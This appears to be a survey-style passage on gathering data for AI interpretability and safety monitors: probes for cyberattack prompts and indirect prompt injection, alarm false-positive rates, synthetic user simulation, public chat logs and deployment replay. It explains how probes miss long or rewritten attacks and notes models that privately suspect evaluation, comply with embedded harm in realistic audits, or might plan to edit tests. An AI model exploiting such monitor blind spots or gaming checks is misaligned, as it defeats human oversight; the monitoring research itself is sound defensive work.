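Evidence from 2024 suggests that moderately long contexts worsen SAE reconstruction only modestly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because their activations contain more features. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), SAE error on attention layers rose with position but was almost flat after 100 tokens. On MLP layers, it peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained SAEs on 1,024-token sequences and tested them on 8,192-token documents. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active latents rose from 50 to 55.

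But 8,192 tokens is less than a twentieth of the coding run, and these tests used documents instead of agent runs. In real runs, length and content change together. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes in a model's persona during long coding sessions, separates length from content by replacing the real history with filler text with the same character count and turn structure. A team could similarly measure an SAE's error on the same final turn after a short history, a long filler history and a real one. If the error rises only with the real history, training on long but unrelated text is unlikely to help.

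### Gemini probes on million-token prompts

Length did far more damage to the cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their datasets differed in several ways besides length:

| Type of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | One Google product | Another product, non-coding only | That other product, coding only |
| Harmless security questions, short or multi-turn | Yes | No | Yes |
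| Short attack requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, harmless or attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |

The ordinary prompts came from user traffic, with personal information removed, and from Gemini's post-training data. Testing on a different product is an easy way to imitate the change that occurs when a company extends a probe to a new service. The training set had only 3,175 examples, of which just 41 were multi-turn attacks.

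The researchers built the long prompts from short coding requests. They had Gemini name related GitHub repositories, kept those with permissive licences, and added enough of their code to nearly fill the context window. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, they placed a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attack prompts because the requests in them matched the short training data. A team that builds long tests from short prompts should check for the same overlap with its training data.

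The probes differed mainly in how they combined per-token scores into a verdict on the whole prompt. An attention probe takes a weighted average. With one attention head, if token $j$ has score $s_j$ and learned attention value $a_j$,

$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{a_j}s_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Suppose a probe gives each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request 20 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a 500-token prompt, the request gets 1,000/(1,000 + 450) = 69% of the total weight. In a 900,000-token prompt, it gets 0.1%, so the probe's output depends almost entirely on the ordinary code. Training only on short prompts does not push the probe toward more extreme weights.

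Taking each head's maximum score and adding these up avoids this dilution, but it gives longer prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 500-token prompt triggers an alarm 0.05% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. As a compromise, a windowed probe computes the attention-weighted average within every stretch of 10 tokens and takes the highest, so a single odd token usually has less effect.

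| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Existing jailbreaks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 2.38% |
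| Attention probe, maximum at test time | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 0.8% | 21.93% |
| Windowed probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 2.64% |
| Windowed probe, maximum at test time | 1.73% | 1.85% | 22.01% | 3.58% | 2.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 2.04% |

Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much. The windowed probes came close to that result after training only on short prompts, so for this one shift, changing the probe's design was almost as good as collecting representative data and much cheaper.

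The test set for long attacks seems to have had 231 prompts, since nearly all the miss rates are multiples of 1/231. If so, the two windowed probes' miss rates of 1.73% and 3.03% are four and seven misses, which are too close to rank the probes. The 1.34% miss rate isn't a multiple of 1/231, and a different researcher ran that evaluation, so it may come from another set of prompts. None of this affects the main finding, since the attention probe missed about 203 of the 231 prompts.

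No method performed best on every distribution shift. The attention probe with a maximum at test time caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, which would make it useless in production. Training on long prompts mostly fixed the problem with length, but the resulting probe still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks and 35.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs, designed a probe that did well on long prompts but missed 11.28% of existing jailbreaks. The search for that design used some long prompts to score candidates, so the probe wasn't developed on short prompts alone.

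The weighted error in the last column can be low even when a probe fails almost completely on one kind of traffic. After first using a ratio of 50 to 1, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, since attacks are rare in practice. With these weights, an attention probe that missed 92.21% of long attacks had an overall error of 0.94%, the same as prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to the best probe's 0.87%.

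Their long prompts represent a user pasting in an enormous codebase rather than a long agent run. The prompts contain no tool results that arrive over time and no sequence of actions by the model. The researchers monitored only inputs and didn't study whether a probe could flag a run partway through.

### Prompt injection in tool results

An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, web page or other tool result, hoping that the agent will follow them. This is called indirect prompt injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect exposure to these injections in eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

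The data comes from runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with simulated tools. Combining four sets of agent instructions, four groups of tasks and six types of attack gave 92 usable settings. The planned total was 61,608 runs for most models. The probe reads one activation per assistant turn, just before the model replies. The label is positive if the latest tool result contains an attack, whether or not the agent obeys it.

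The researchers trained the probes on 8 settings. The strictest test used 16 other settings in which the tasks, the type of attack and the agent's instructions were all new. Probes at the best layer of each model reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979. That range is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the same test.

Researchers working with only 80 agent runs had earlier warned that such probes may learn quirks of a dataset instead of recognising injections. To investigate, Dong and colleagues varied the size of the training set for Qwen3-8B. With few examples, the probe quickly did well on its training data but lagged on the strict test, as expected if it were learning quirks. The gap narrowed as the training set grew, and with 256 examples the AUROC on the strict test was 0.909.

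Without retraining, the probes with the largest training set reached an AUROC of 0.965 on 15,147 turns from two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn. At intermediate training set sizes, AUROC improved faster on these benchmarks than on the strict AgentDojo split. A new benchmark is therefore not always a harder test than a careful split of the old one.

Training on more varied settings generally helped, but sometimes only a little. For GLM-5.2, a probe trained on a single setting scored 0.944 on the strict test, compared with 0.949 for one trained on all eight.

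On-policy data also seemed to matter little here. A Qwen3-8B probe that read other models' transcripts did about as well as those models' own probes. That makes sense because this label depends on text that no model in the experiment wrote as its own turn. The same may not hold for a probe for detecting an agent's plan to cheat, since the evidence may exist only in the activations of the model that made the plan.

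Public agent data has its own biases. Injected results preceded 16% to 25% of the turns in the GLM-5.2 datasets, surely far more than in ordinary use. The researchers also capped the context at 32,000 tokens and discarded runs that exceeded it, so their findings don't cover very long runs. In the Nemotron data, *Beyond the Black Box* uses the reference next action to label whether a tool is needed and assigns risk levels by keyword. A probe trained on those labels learns what a reference agent should do, which can differ from what a deployed agent is about to do.

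### From good rankings to usable alarms

An AUROC near 0.95 for single turns doesn't guarantee a usable monitor for whole runs. If a probe wrongly flags a share $p$ of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of $n$ turns is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a tool raises a false alarm on 5% of turns and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% in a 10-turn run, 64% in a 20-turn run, and nearly 100% in a 200-turn run. To keep false alarms below 5% of 200-turn runs, the rate per turn would have to be about 0.026%. Errors within a run tend to occur together, so the real rate per run is usually lower than this calculation gives. A team can't tell how much lower from scores on separate turns, so it has to count the runs that contain false alarms.

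*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a monitor can rank cases well and still work badly as an alarm. Gao also used AgentDojo, but for the harder task of predicting whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B would carry out the injected instructions. The agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao counted false alarms by case, not by attempt. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but with its threshold fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0%. The number of unsafe cases fell just short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance, so the exact rates are uncertain.

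The number of independent runs also limits how low a false-alarm rate a team can certify. To be 95% confident that a threshold produces at most 5% false alarms, a team needs at least 59 independent harmless cases ($\log 0.05/\log 0.95$, rounded up), even if none of them triggers an alarm. Gao had only 23 on a web-agent benchmark, which was too few to certify even a 10% limit, and more tokens from the same 23 runs would not have helped.

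### Collecting and storing the activations

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. The team recorded activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens and trained an SAE on them. Each eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten nodes needed about six hours. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week.

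Goodfire made its main saving by collecting activations from finished transcripts instead of during generation. A model generates one token at a time, but it can process the tokens of an existing transcript in parallel. To use the GPUs fully, the server combines tokens from unrelated transcripts and splits long transcripts into chunks. The software therefore has to label each activation with its transcript and position, then put the activations back in order.

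The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the 180,000-token coding run would need 2 gigabytes of storage and 13 seconds on one node. The real time would probably be longer, because attention requires more computation per token in long contexts. Keeping only 2,000 activations from the run would reduce storage to 22 megabytes, but it wouldn't reduce computation much, because the model still has to process everything before the last selected token.

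Storing activations is most useful when a team wants to try many probes. Kramár and colleagues saved activations from one layer to disk so they could test new designs without running Gemini again. They note that another team preferred to regenerate activations during training, because its probes read many layers and storage grows with the number of layers. Even with one layer, the long training prompts didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. A custom loading system improved hardware use about fivefold.

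Replaying a transcript gives the right activations only if the transcript contains exactly what the model received. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), which audits agents with an activation verbalizer, labels every activation by whether it came from the exact original prompt or from one rebuilt from saved fields. It warns that an apparent signal in a rebuilt prompt may be an artifact of the reconstruction. Mismatches are a particular concern in long runs, because an agent's software may shorten old tool results or summarise the run's history to save space. The final log can then contain text that was no longer in the model's context when it acted.

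### Reading a long run with a verbalizer

Probes and SAEs can process every token of a long run, but a verbalizer would need too much compute to do so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one that writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and they consider it impractical to use it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing every token of the coding run would take about 90 million tokens of output.

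A team therefore has to choose which positions to read. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* reads only the last token before the model's decision. *REVEAL* (2026), which studies how models' internal states change during agent runs, takes activations at the end of the input and at the first and last words of each reply. Using *REVEAL*'s positions on a 200-turn run would require 600 descriptions and about 300,000 output tokens, which takes a lot of compute but is possible for a few suspicious cases.

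Sampling positions near the start of a reply is reasonable for some purposes. In two Qwen models, Dong and colleagues found that signs of prompt injection were clearest there and weaker after the model had written its tool call. But a model could form a plan to edit a test in the middle of a long stretch of reasoning, and sampling only near the start would skip that part.

Reading more tokens may not be enough either. In the evaluation where 50 random tokens caught fewer transcripts than the model's written output did, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also read tokens right next to the written suspicion. The descriptions at those tokens didn't mention the suspicion.

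A probe that takes little compute could scan the whole run and select positions for the verbalizer, but the verbalizer would never process a passage that the probe missed. The team could catch a few of those misses by adding some randomly chosen positions. With runs of 180,000 tokens, though, the team would need many runs to estimate how often the probe misses a short passage.

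## Synthetic text that imitates deployment

A team may need thousands of separate conversations or agent runs but be unable to collect them because the product hasn't launched or privacy rules block access to its logs. A language model can write substitutes in almost any quantity, but a tool that works on this synthetic text may not work on real traffic.

### From a list of uses to a corpus

1. List the kinds of use the product will get, with the format, length, language and tools of each.
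2. Have a language model play the user and write messages for each kind.
3. Put the messages into the production chat template and let the studied model reply.
4. Remove duplicates, broken formats and examples with wrong labels.
5. Compare the result with any real sample available, for instance with the classifier test.
6. Change the simulated user's instructions to reduce the differences, and repeat.

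The third step makes the data on-policy, as in *Gemma Scope 2*. Suppose a conversation has one user message $u$ and one reply $a$. In deployment, the message comes from a distribution $q(u)$ and the studied model $m$ writes the reply. In the synthetic corpus, a simulator $g$ writes the message and some model $r$ replies. The KL divergence between the two kinds of conversation splits into two parts:

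$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,m\,\|\,g\,r) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g) + \mathbb{E}_{u\sim q}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(m(\cdot|u)\,\|\,r(\cdot|u)\big)\big]$$

If the studied model writes the replies itself, with the production system prompt and sampling settings, the second term is zero and all of the remaining difference comes from the user messages. In a longer conversation, the simulator must also react to each reply as a person would. An agent run also requires simulated tool results.

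### Simulated users

Language models are wordy and polite when they simulate users. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a person searching for information averaged 37.5 words per message, while real people averaged 12.8. Better prompts barely helped. A classifier could still separate simulated sessions from real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.85 after an instruction to be terse, a loop of repeated revisions, or examples of real terse messages.

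*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Of real customers' turns, 29.0% were short, compared with 1.0% when GPT-4o simulated the customer, and 15.3% were polite, compared with 49.0%. Real customers also complained that a policy was ridiculous, while simulators tended to politely try another approach. A corpus generated with cooperative simulated users may therefore lack the conversations that put a model under the most pressure.

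The fifth step is more useful if it separates behaviours that the simulator misses from behaviours that it invents. Mehri and colleagues had a language model describe each user's behaviour under six headings, such as how the user makes requests and gives background. They grouped the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared each cluster's share of the real and simulated conversations. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{real}\,\|\,\text{simulated})$ is high when the simulator misses common behaviours, and the reverse divergence is high when it produces behaviours that real users rarely show. Mehri and colleagues gave each simulator a goal taken from a real conversation, so differences in topic can't explain much of the gap between real and simulated behaviour.

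On writing tasks, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between even the closest simulator and real users was about 20 times that between two groups of real users. Two 8-billion-parameter models trained to imitate users did about as well as the best closed models, though one had trained on conversations that overlap with the test data. A mix of two simulators with complementary habits was closer to real users than either one alone. In a preliminary test, a base model imitated users better than its chat version did, so some of the simulators' excess politeness may come from chat training.

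### How many examples, and of which kinds

Probes need far less data than SAEs, so a team can generate a probe's whole training set. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on up to 590 synthetic conversations and tested them on 14 other sets of conversations, four reused from earlier work and ten built for the study from existing sources. The probes were trained to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four models wrote the synthetic conversations from either a general prompt that defined the concept or a detailed one that also described the kinds of conversation in the test data.

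Averaged over the four generators, the AUROCs for probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT were:

| Concept | General prompt, 590 examples | Detailed prompt, 80 examples | Detailed prompt, 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Follows the instruction | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

A probe trained on the test distribution itself reached about 0.98 on all three concepts, so the shortfall comes from the synthetic data.

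Probes for instruction-following needed more examples because examples of one kind of conversation help little with another. For instance, learning to recognise an unjustified refusal does little to help a probe recognise a reply that contradicts a supplied document. For every concept, the probes got half of their eventual improvement on a given kind of conversation from about 7 to 11 examples of that kind.

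A team can check in advance whether kinds substitute, without any real traffic. It trains a probe on one kind of generated conversation, tests it on the others, and calls the AUROC $T$. With $K$ kinds, the number of mixed examples needed to match one example of the right kind is roughly

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

If transfer is perfect, $R$ is 1. If transfer is no better than chance, $R$ is $K$, because only one mixed example in $K$ helps. For instruction-following, with six kinds and a $T$ of 0.80, the formula gives 3, but the measured value was about 5. The formula is good enough for setting a budget but not for predicting a score.

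Probes trained on real examples of one kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on that kind, while probes trained on generated examples levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 as more were added. Prompts that a language model wrote after seeing real samples raised that plateau by up to 0.23, but filtering the generated text by vocabulary and shape had no effect. If a team has a few real conversations, using them to write better prompts seems more useful than generating another thousand examples from the old prompts. These experiments capped conversations at 1,024 tokens, so they provide little evidence about agent runs.

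### Letting the model write freely

Models can also generate synthetic text without trying to imitate users. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave each model only the beginning-of-sequence token and let it continue. They trained SAEs on about 100 million tokens of the model's own output (150 million for the largest model). They argued that outside text may go beyond what the model learned, and that an SAE trained on it may learn quirks of the dataset instead of the model's own concepts.

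A latent counts as fake if it fires on more than 10% of random token sequences run through the model, and the fake-feature ratio is the share of fake latents in the dictionary. The ratio was lower for SAEs trained on the model's own text in five of seven models. The two exceptions were Pythia models, which had already been trained on one of the web corpora in the comparison, the Pile.

The label "fake" may be wrong for some latents. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that many frequently firing latents have real functions, such as tracking a token's position. A position latent should fire on random tokens too. A lower ratio could therefore mean that an SAE has fewer artifacts or that it has missed some of the model's general-purpose features.

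Cho and colleagues also trained each SAE twice from different random starts and counted the latents that had a close match in the other run. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents matched when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% for instruction datasets, which were unfamiliar to this base model. Text generated by the smaller Pythia 1.4B gave 23%, which is modest evidence for generating the text with the model being studied. But for all five models compared on web text, at least one web corpus gave a higher match rate than the model's own text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 10.7% with the Pile and 9.1% with self-generated text.

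A lack of variety may explain this. The first tokens of Gemma 2B's samples covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) similarly describes freely sampled text as concentrated on what is already most probable under the model. The SAEs trained on self-generated text still did best in 12 of 18 probing comparisons, so the narrower corpus didn't make them worse overall.

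Free sampling produces text from the right model, but the text doesn't reflect how people use that model. In the notation above, it replaces the users' distribution $q(u)$ with the model's own distribution over text, which for a base model is mostly web pages. None of the models tested was a chat model. A team could start a chat model at the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it generates both the question and the answer. That would produce the right format, but presumably with the same overly polite users.

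### Filling gaps in feature coverage

An SAE can also show what a synthetic dataset lacks. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, begin with a small seed dataset and a large "anchor" collection of text relevant to the task. They record which latents fire in each, and have a language model select the latents relevant to the task. Feature activation coverage is then

$$\mathrm{FAC} = \frac{\text{relevant latents that fire in the generated data}}{\text{relevant latents that fire in the anchor data}}$$

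For each missing latent, a language model writes candidate texts based on the latent's description. The SAE scores them, and the language model then writes a second round using two of the texts as examples, one that activates the latent strongly and one that activates it weakly. Only texts that pass a threshold go into the dataset. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on such data to detect toxic requests, its AUPRC (a ranking score suited to rare positives) rose from 39.0% to 62.6%. The best rival method reached 58.8%. Across datasets for this task, coverage and AUPRC had a correlation of 0.95.

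A corpus can have high coverage without being representative. A latent that fires in 20% of real messages and 0.1% of synthetic ones counts as covered, because coverage measures only whether a latent fires at all. The score also does not fall if the synthetic data is full of things users never write. And a corpus can activate every latent but miss combinations that matter, such as a polite tone with a harmful request.

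Using coverage to improve interpretability data is also somewhat circular. The method can't find concepts the dictionary lacks, because its list of missing latents includes only latents already in the dictionary. The final filter keeps text on which a latent fires strongly, so an SAE evaluated on that text will look better than it should. Li and colleagues designed the method for training models, where a wide range of examples can matter more than their proportions. For interpretability, it is better suited to finding gaps in a corpus than to setting its proportions, and it still needs an anchor collection that resembles deployment.

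### Personal data in Rakuten's messages

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports a test of probes trained on synthetic data against real traffic from Rakuten, a Japanese company. The probes find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that Rakuten can remove them before further processing. Goodfire sells interpretability services, so it has an interest in a favourable result, though it also reports where a rival method performed better.

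To avoid training on customers' personal data, the team used only synthetic examples, and Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production messages. The probes read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a "sidecar" model that runs alongside the main one. For each token, a probe predicts one of the four types of personal data or none. The team compared these methods:

- probes on the raw activations
- probes on the latents of an SAE with 32,768 latents
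- attention probes on either kind of input
- DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the team fine-tuned for the task

Each method was tested on three sets of English and Japanese messages. The first came from the same generator as the training data. The second mixed examples from that generator with synthetic ones that imitated the formatting and class balance of production. The third consisted of real messages, which varied more in format and length and had a different mix of personal data. The main measure was recall, the share of actual personal data that a method finds, because a missed address is worse than a false alarm.

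The SAE probes kept their recall on real messages much better than the raw-activation probes. Attention probes fell in between, even after the team tried many settings and several designs. DeBERTa matched the SAE probes when a method had to mark the exact boundaries of each item, and beat them when marking at least half of an item's tokens was enough.

Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, although the fine-tuned model would have been at least as good if Rakuten had needed only this one detector. Goodfire argues that a team can add new probes to the same sidecar with little training and almost no extra running cost, without affecting the existing ones. The SAE probe also cost 10 to 500 times less to run than large language models with comparable accuracy. Prompting the sidecar itself to find personal data gave an F1 score (which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct) of 51%,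 while the SAE probe that read its activations scored 96%.

### Why the SAE probes did better

The result surprised Goodfire because earlier research had suggested the opposite. Kantamneni and colleagues had tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets under ordinary conditions. For each dataset, they used validation scores to choose between an SAE probe and other methods. They selected the SAE probe on 14 datasets, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average test score. The results of their covariate-shift tests, described earlier, were also unfavorable to SAE probes.

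In one of those tests, a latent that fires on "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Removing seemingly irrelevant latents from the probe helped on some datasets, but the gains were much smaller than the drop, so the main problem was that the relevant latents didn't transfer.

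Goodfire offers four possible reasons for the different result. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier tests. Its SAE had 8 latents per activation dimension, while most earlier work used 32, and a larger dictionary may split concepts into variants that transfer badly. The Rakuten task labels individual tokens instead of whole prompts. And much of the data is Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

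The language explanation has some support, since the SAE probes lost their advantage on English-only data in a test without any shift. The SAE had also trained on English and Japanese web text, which may have protected it from a failure like the one with "living room". Keeping the SAE fixed may also have helped, though Goodfire doesn't list this possibility. The SAE had learned its latents from real text, and only the final classifier could adapt to the quirks of the synthetic examples.

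Kantamneni and colleagues have far more datasets, but Goodfire has real production traffic, which those datasets only approximate. A team can't tell from either result which method will work best on a new product, but it can find out by testing the methods on a small set of real data. Rakuten could run such a test even though it kept real messages out of training.

A probe trained on synthetic data can also learn to detect who wrote the text. On a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. A probe trained on synthetic examples of cheating and real examples of honest work could score well by using a similar cue. Checkervarty largely avoided this problem in his test data by pairing a positive and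 a negative reply to the same user message.

### When the model takes the text for a test

Pairing doesn't help if the model represents the whole scenario as a test. A deception probe might then learn to detect deception combined with evaluation awareness, and miss deception in conversations that the model represents as real. An SAE could also use some of its latents to represent artificial scenarios. People reading the transcripts may not notice the problem, because the model's output may not show any sign of it.

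Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their activation verbalizer to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the verbalizer's description at any of those tokens mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, some of the verbalizer's descriptions included the benchmark's name.

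They then had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within noise. Because some tasks depended on the system prompts, they left those unchanged, so any artificial cues in the system prompts remained.

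A team could use the same procedure to compare synthetic conversations with real traffic, but false alarms would limit what it could detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% false-alarm rate on Claude Code sessions (2 of 50) as an approximate noise floor. With so few sessions, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 13%, so a score of 6% on a synthetic corpus would be very little evidence that the corpus differs from real traffic.

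The score also depends on how many tokens the team reads. If false alarms were independent, a 4% rate with 50 tokens would become 15% with 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure isn't calibrated, so a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The score can only show whether one set of transcripts produces more signs of suspicion than another under the same sampling and grading.

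Linear probes would take less compute than a verbalizer, but current ones measure realism poorly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests ten of them, and the best reached a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. The probes that Devbunova found were detecting benchmark layout also classified every prompt from two well-known collections of harmful requests as deployment, so they would rate a corpus built from those collections as realistic.

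Another way to measure realism is to ask a model directly. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed models a simulated safety audit and a real transcript and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. Models picked audits of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10% of comparisons and audits of GPT-5.5 in 1%.

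In a setup meant to improve on this, the simulator drafted four versions of each action and revised each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the audited model. The copy then chose the version that looked most like real use. This cost about as much as extending an audit from 30 turns to 235. The win rate rose to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Some of this gain may reflect how one model judges realism, since copies of the same model gave the criticism and judged the results.

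In a separate test on coding tasks, running the audited model inside a real coding tool such as Claude Code raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The real tool supplies the system prompt, tool definitions and reminders that a simulator would otherwise have to invent. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

The models also behaved differently in the more realistic audits. In ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when a scenario's harmful purpose was explicit. In the realistic versions, the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually, and the model more often went along with it, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. A probe trained only on the explicit scenarios would have had few activations from this kind of failure in its training data.

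Making a scenario more realistic can also make it less suited to its purpose. The audits followed their original instructions less closely after revision, especially when GPT-5.5 wrote the critiques. Only about 9% of its critiques took the audit's specific goal into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A team that revises synthetic examples this way should label them again, because a scenario written to elicit cheating may no longer contain any.

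## Real conversations: public logs and replayed production traffic

Real users are ruder and terser than simulated ones, and their messages rarely look like tests. Outside researchers can download public logs of real conversations, and companies can reuse their own traffic. Both sources cover only a particular group of users, and the model in the conversations is usually not the one under study.

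### Two public logs

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a free website where anyone could chat with one model or compare two side by side. Users agreed to the release of their conversations by accepting the site's terms of use. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two chatbots that gave users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users had to consent twice, the second time specifically to publication.

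| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to April 2024 |
| Users, counted by IP address | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Models | 25, about half the chats with Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 (76%), GPT-4 (24%) |
| Exchanges per conversation | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average user message | 70 tokens | 296 tokens |
| Average reply | 215 tokens | 441 tokens |
| Share in English | 78% | 53% |
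| User messages flagged as toxic | 3.1% | 6.1% |

The toxicity figures come from OpenAI's moderation tool, and the one for LMSYS-Chat-1M is based on a sample of only 1,000. A few very long messages raise WildChat's average message length, and the standard deviation of message lengths is about 1,600 tokens.

How each team found its users affected what those users wrote. Most LMSYS users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. Zheng and colleagues analyzed the topics and found that most questions were about coding and software. They also found clusters of near-identical prompts, probably submitted by scripts, and chose not to filter them out. A team that trains an SAE on this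 log should probably remove the near-duplicates first, because the SAE may otherwise use latents to represent them.

WildChat has more fiction and less code. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations, 62% of opening prompts asked for creative writing or similar help, and 7% were about coding. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing both logs, shows a cluster of WildChat users writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney and a cluster of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations about chemistry. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people with requests they wouldn't make from a registered account. They also note that links on Reddit may have brought in too many users from a few communities.

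*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a newer and larger release of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, and programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. WildChat users as a whole most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence between their topics of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for Copilot's light users.

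Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat doesn't represent typical use. That seems right for the average consumer, but Copilot isn't a neutral standard either. About 50–60% of its tasks were simple factual lookups, unsurprisingly for an assistant attached to a search engine. WildChat could well be the closer match for a team building a writing assistant.

The newer release runs to July 2025. A team would want its most recent conversations most, but those also need the most filtering. The later months contain huge spikes of automated traffic, in which one template is repeated to translate text or extract names. Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything from September 2024 onwards for this reason.

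Neither log can replace data from agent runs. Free public chat sites also don't record what happens inside a company's support assistant or an employee's coding tool. The users in the original logs talked to models from 2023 and early 2024, so they presumably asked for things those models could do.

The old replies are easier to fix, because the model being studied can write new ones, as in the recipes for chat data described earlier. OpenAI built a forecasting method on the same idea and extended it to later messages.

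### Replaying traffic with a new model

The method is called Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues, whose work on separating sources of forecast error came up earlier, use it to predict how often an unreleased model will misbehave:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent, de-identified traffic of the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
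2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close to production as possible.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

The first step is a form of turn sampling, which suits a forecast of how often a reply will go wrong.

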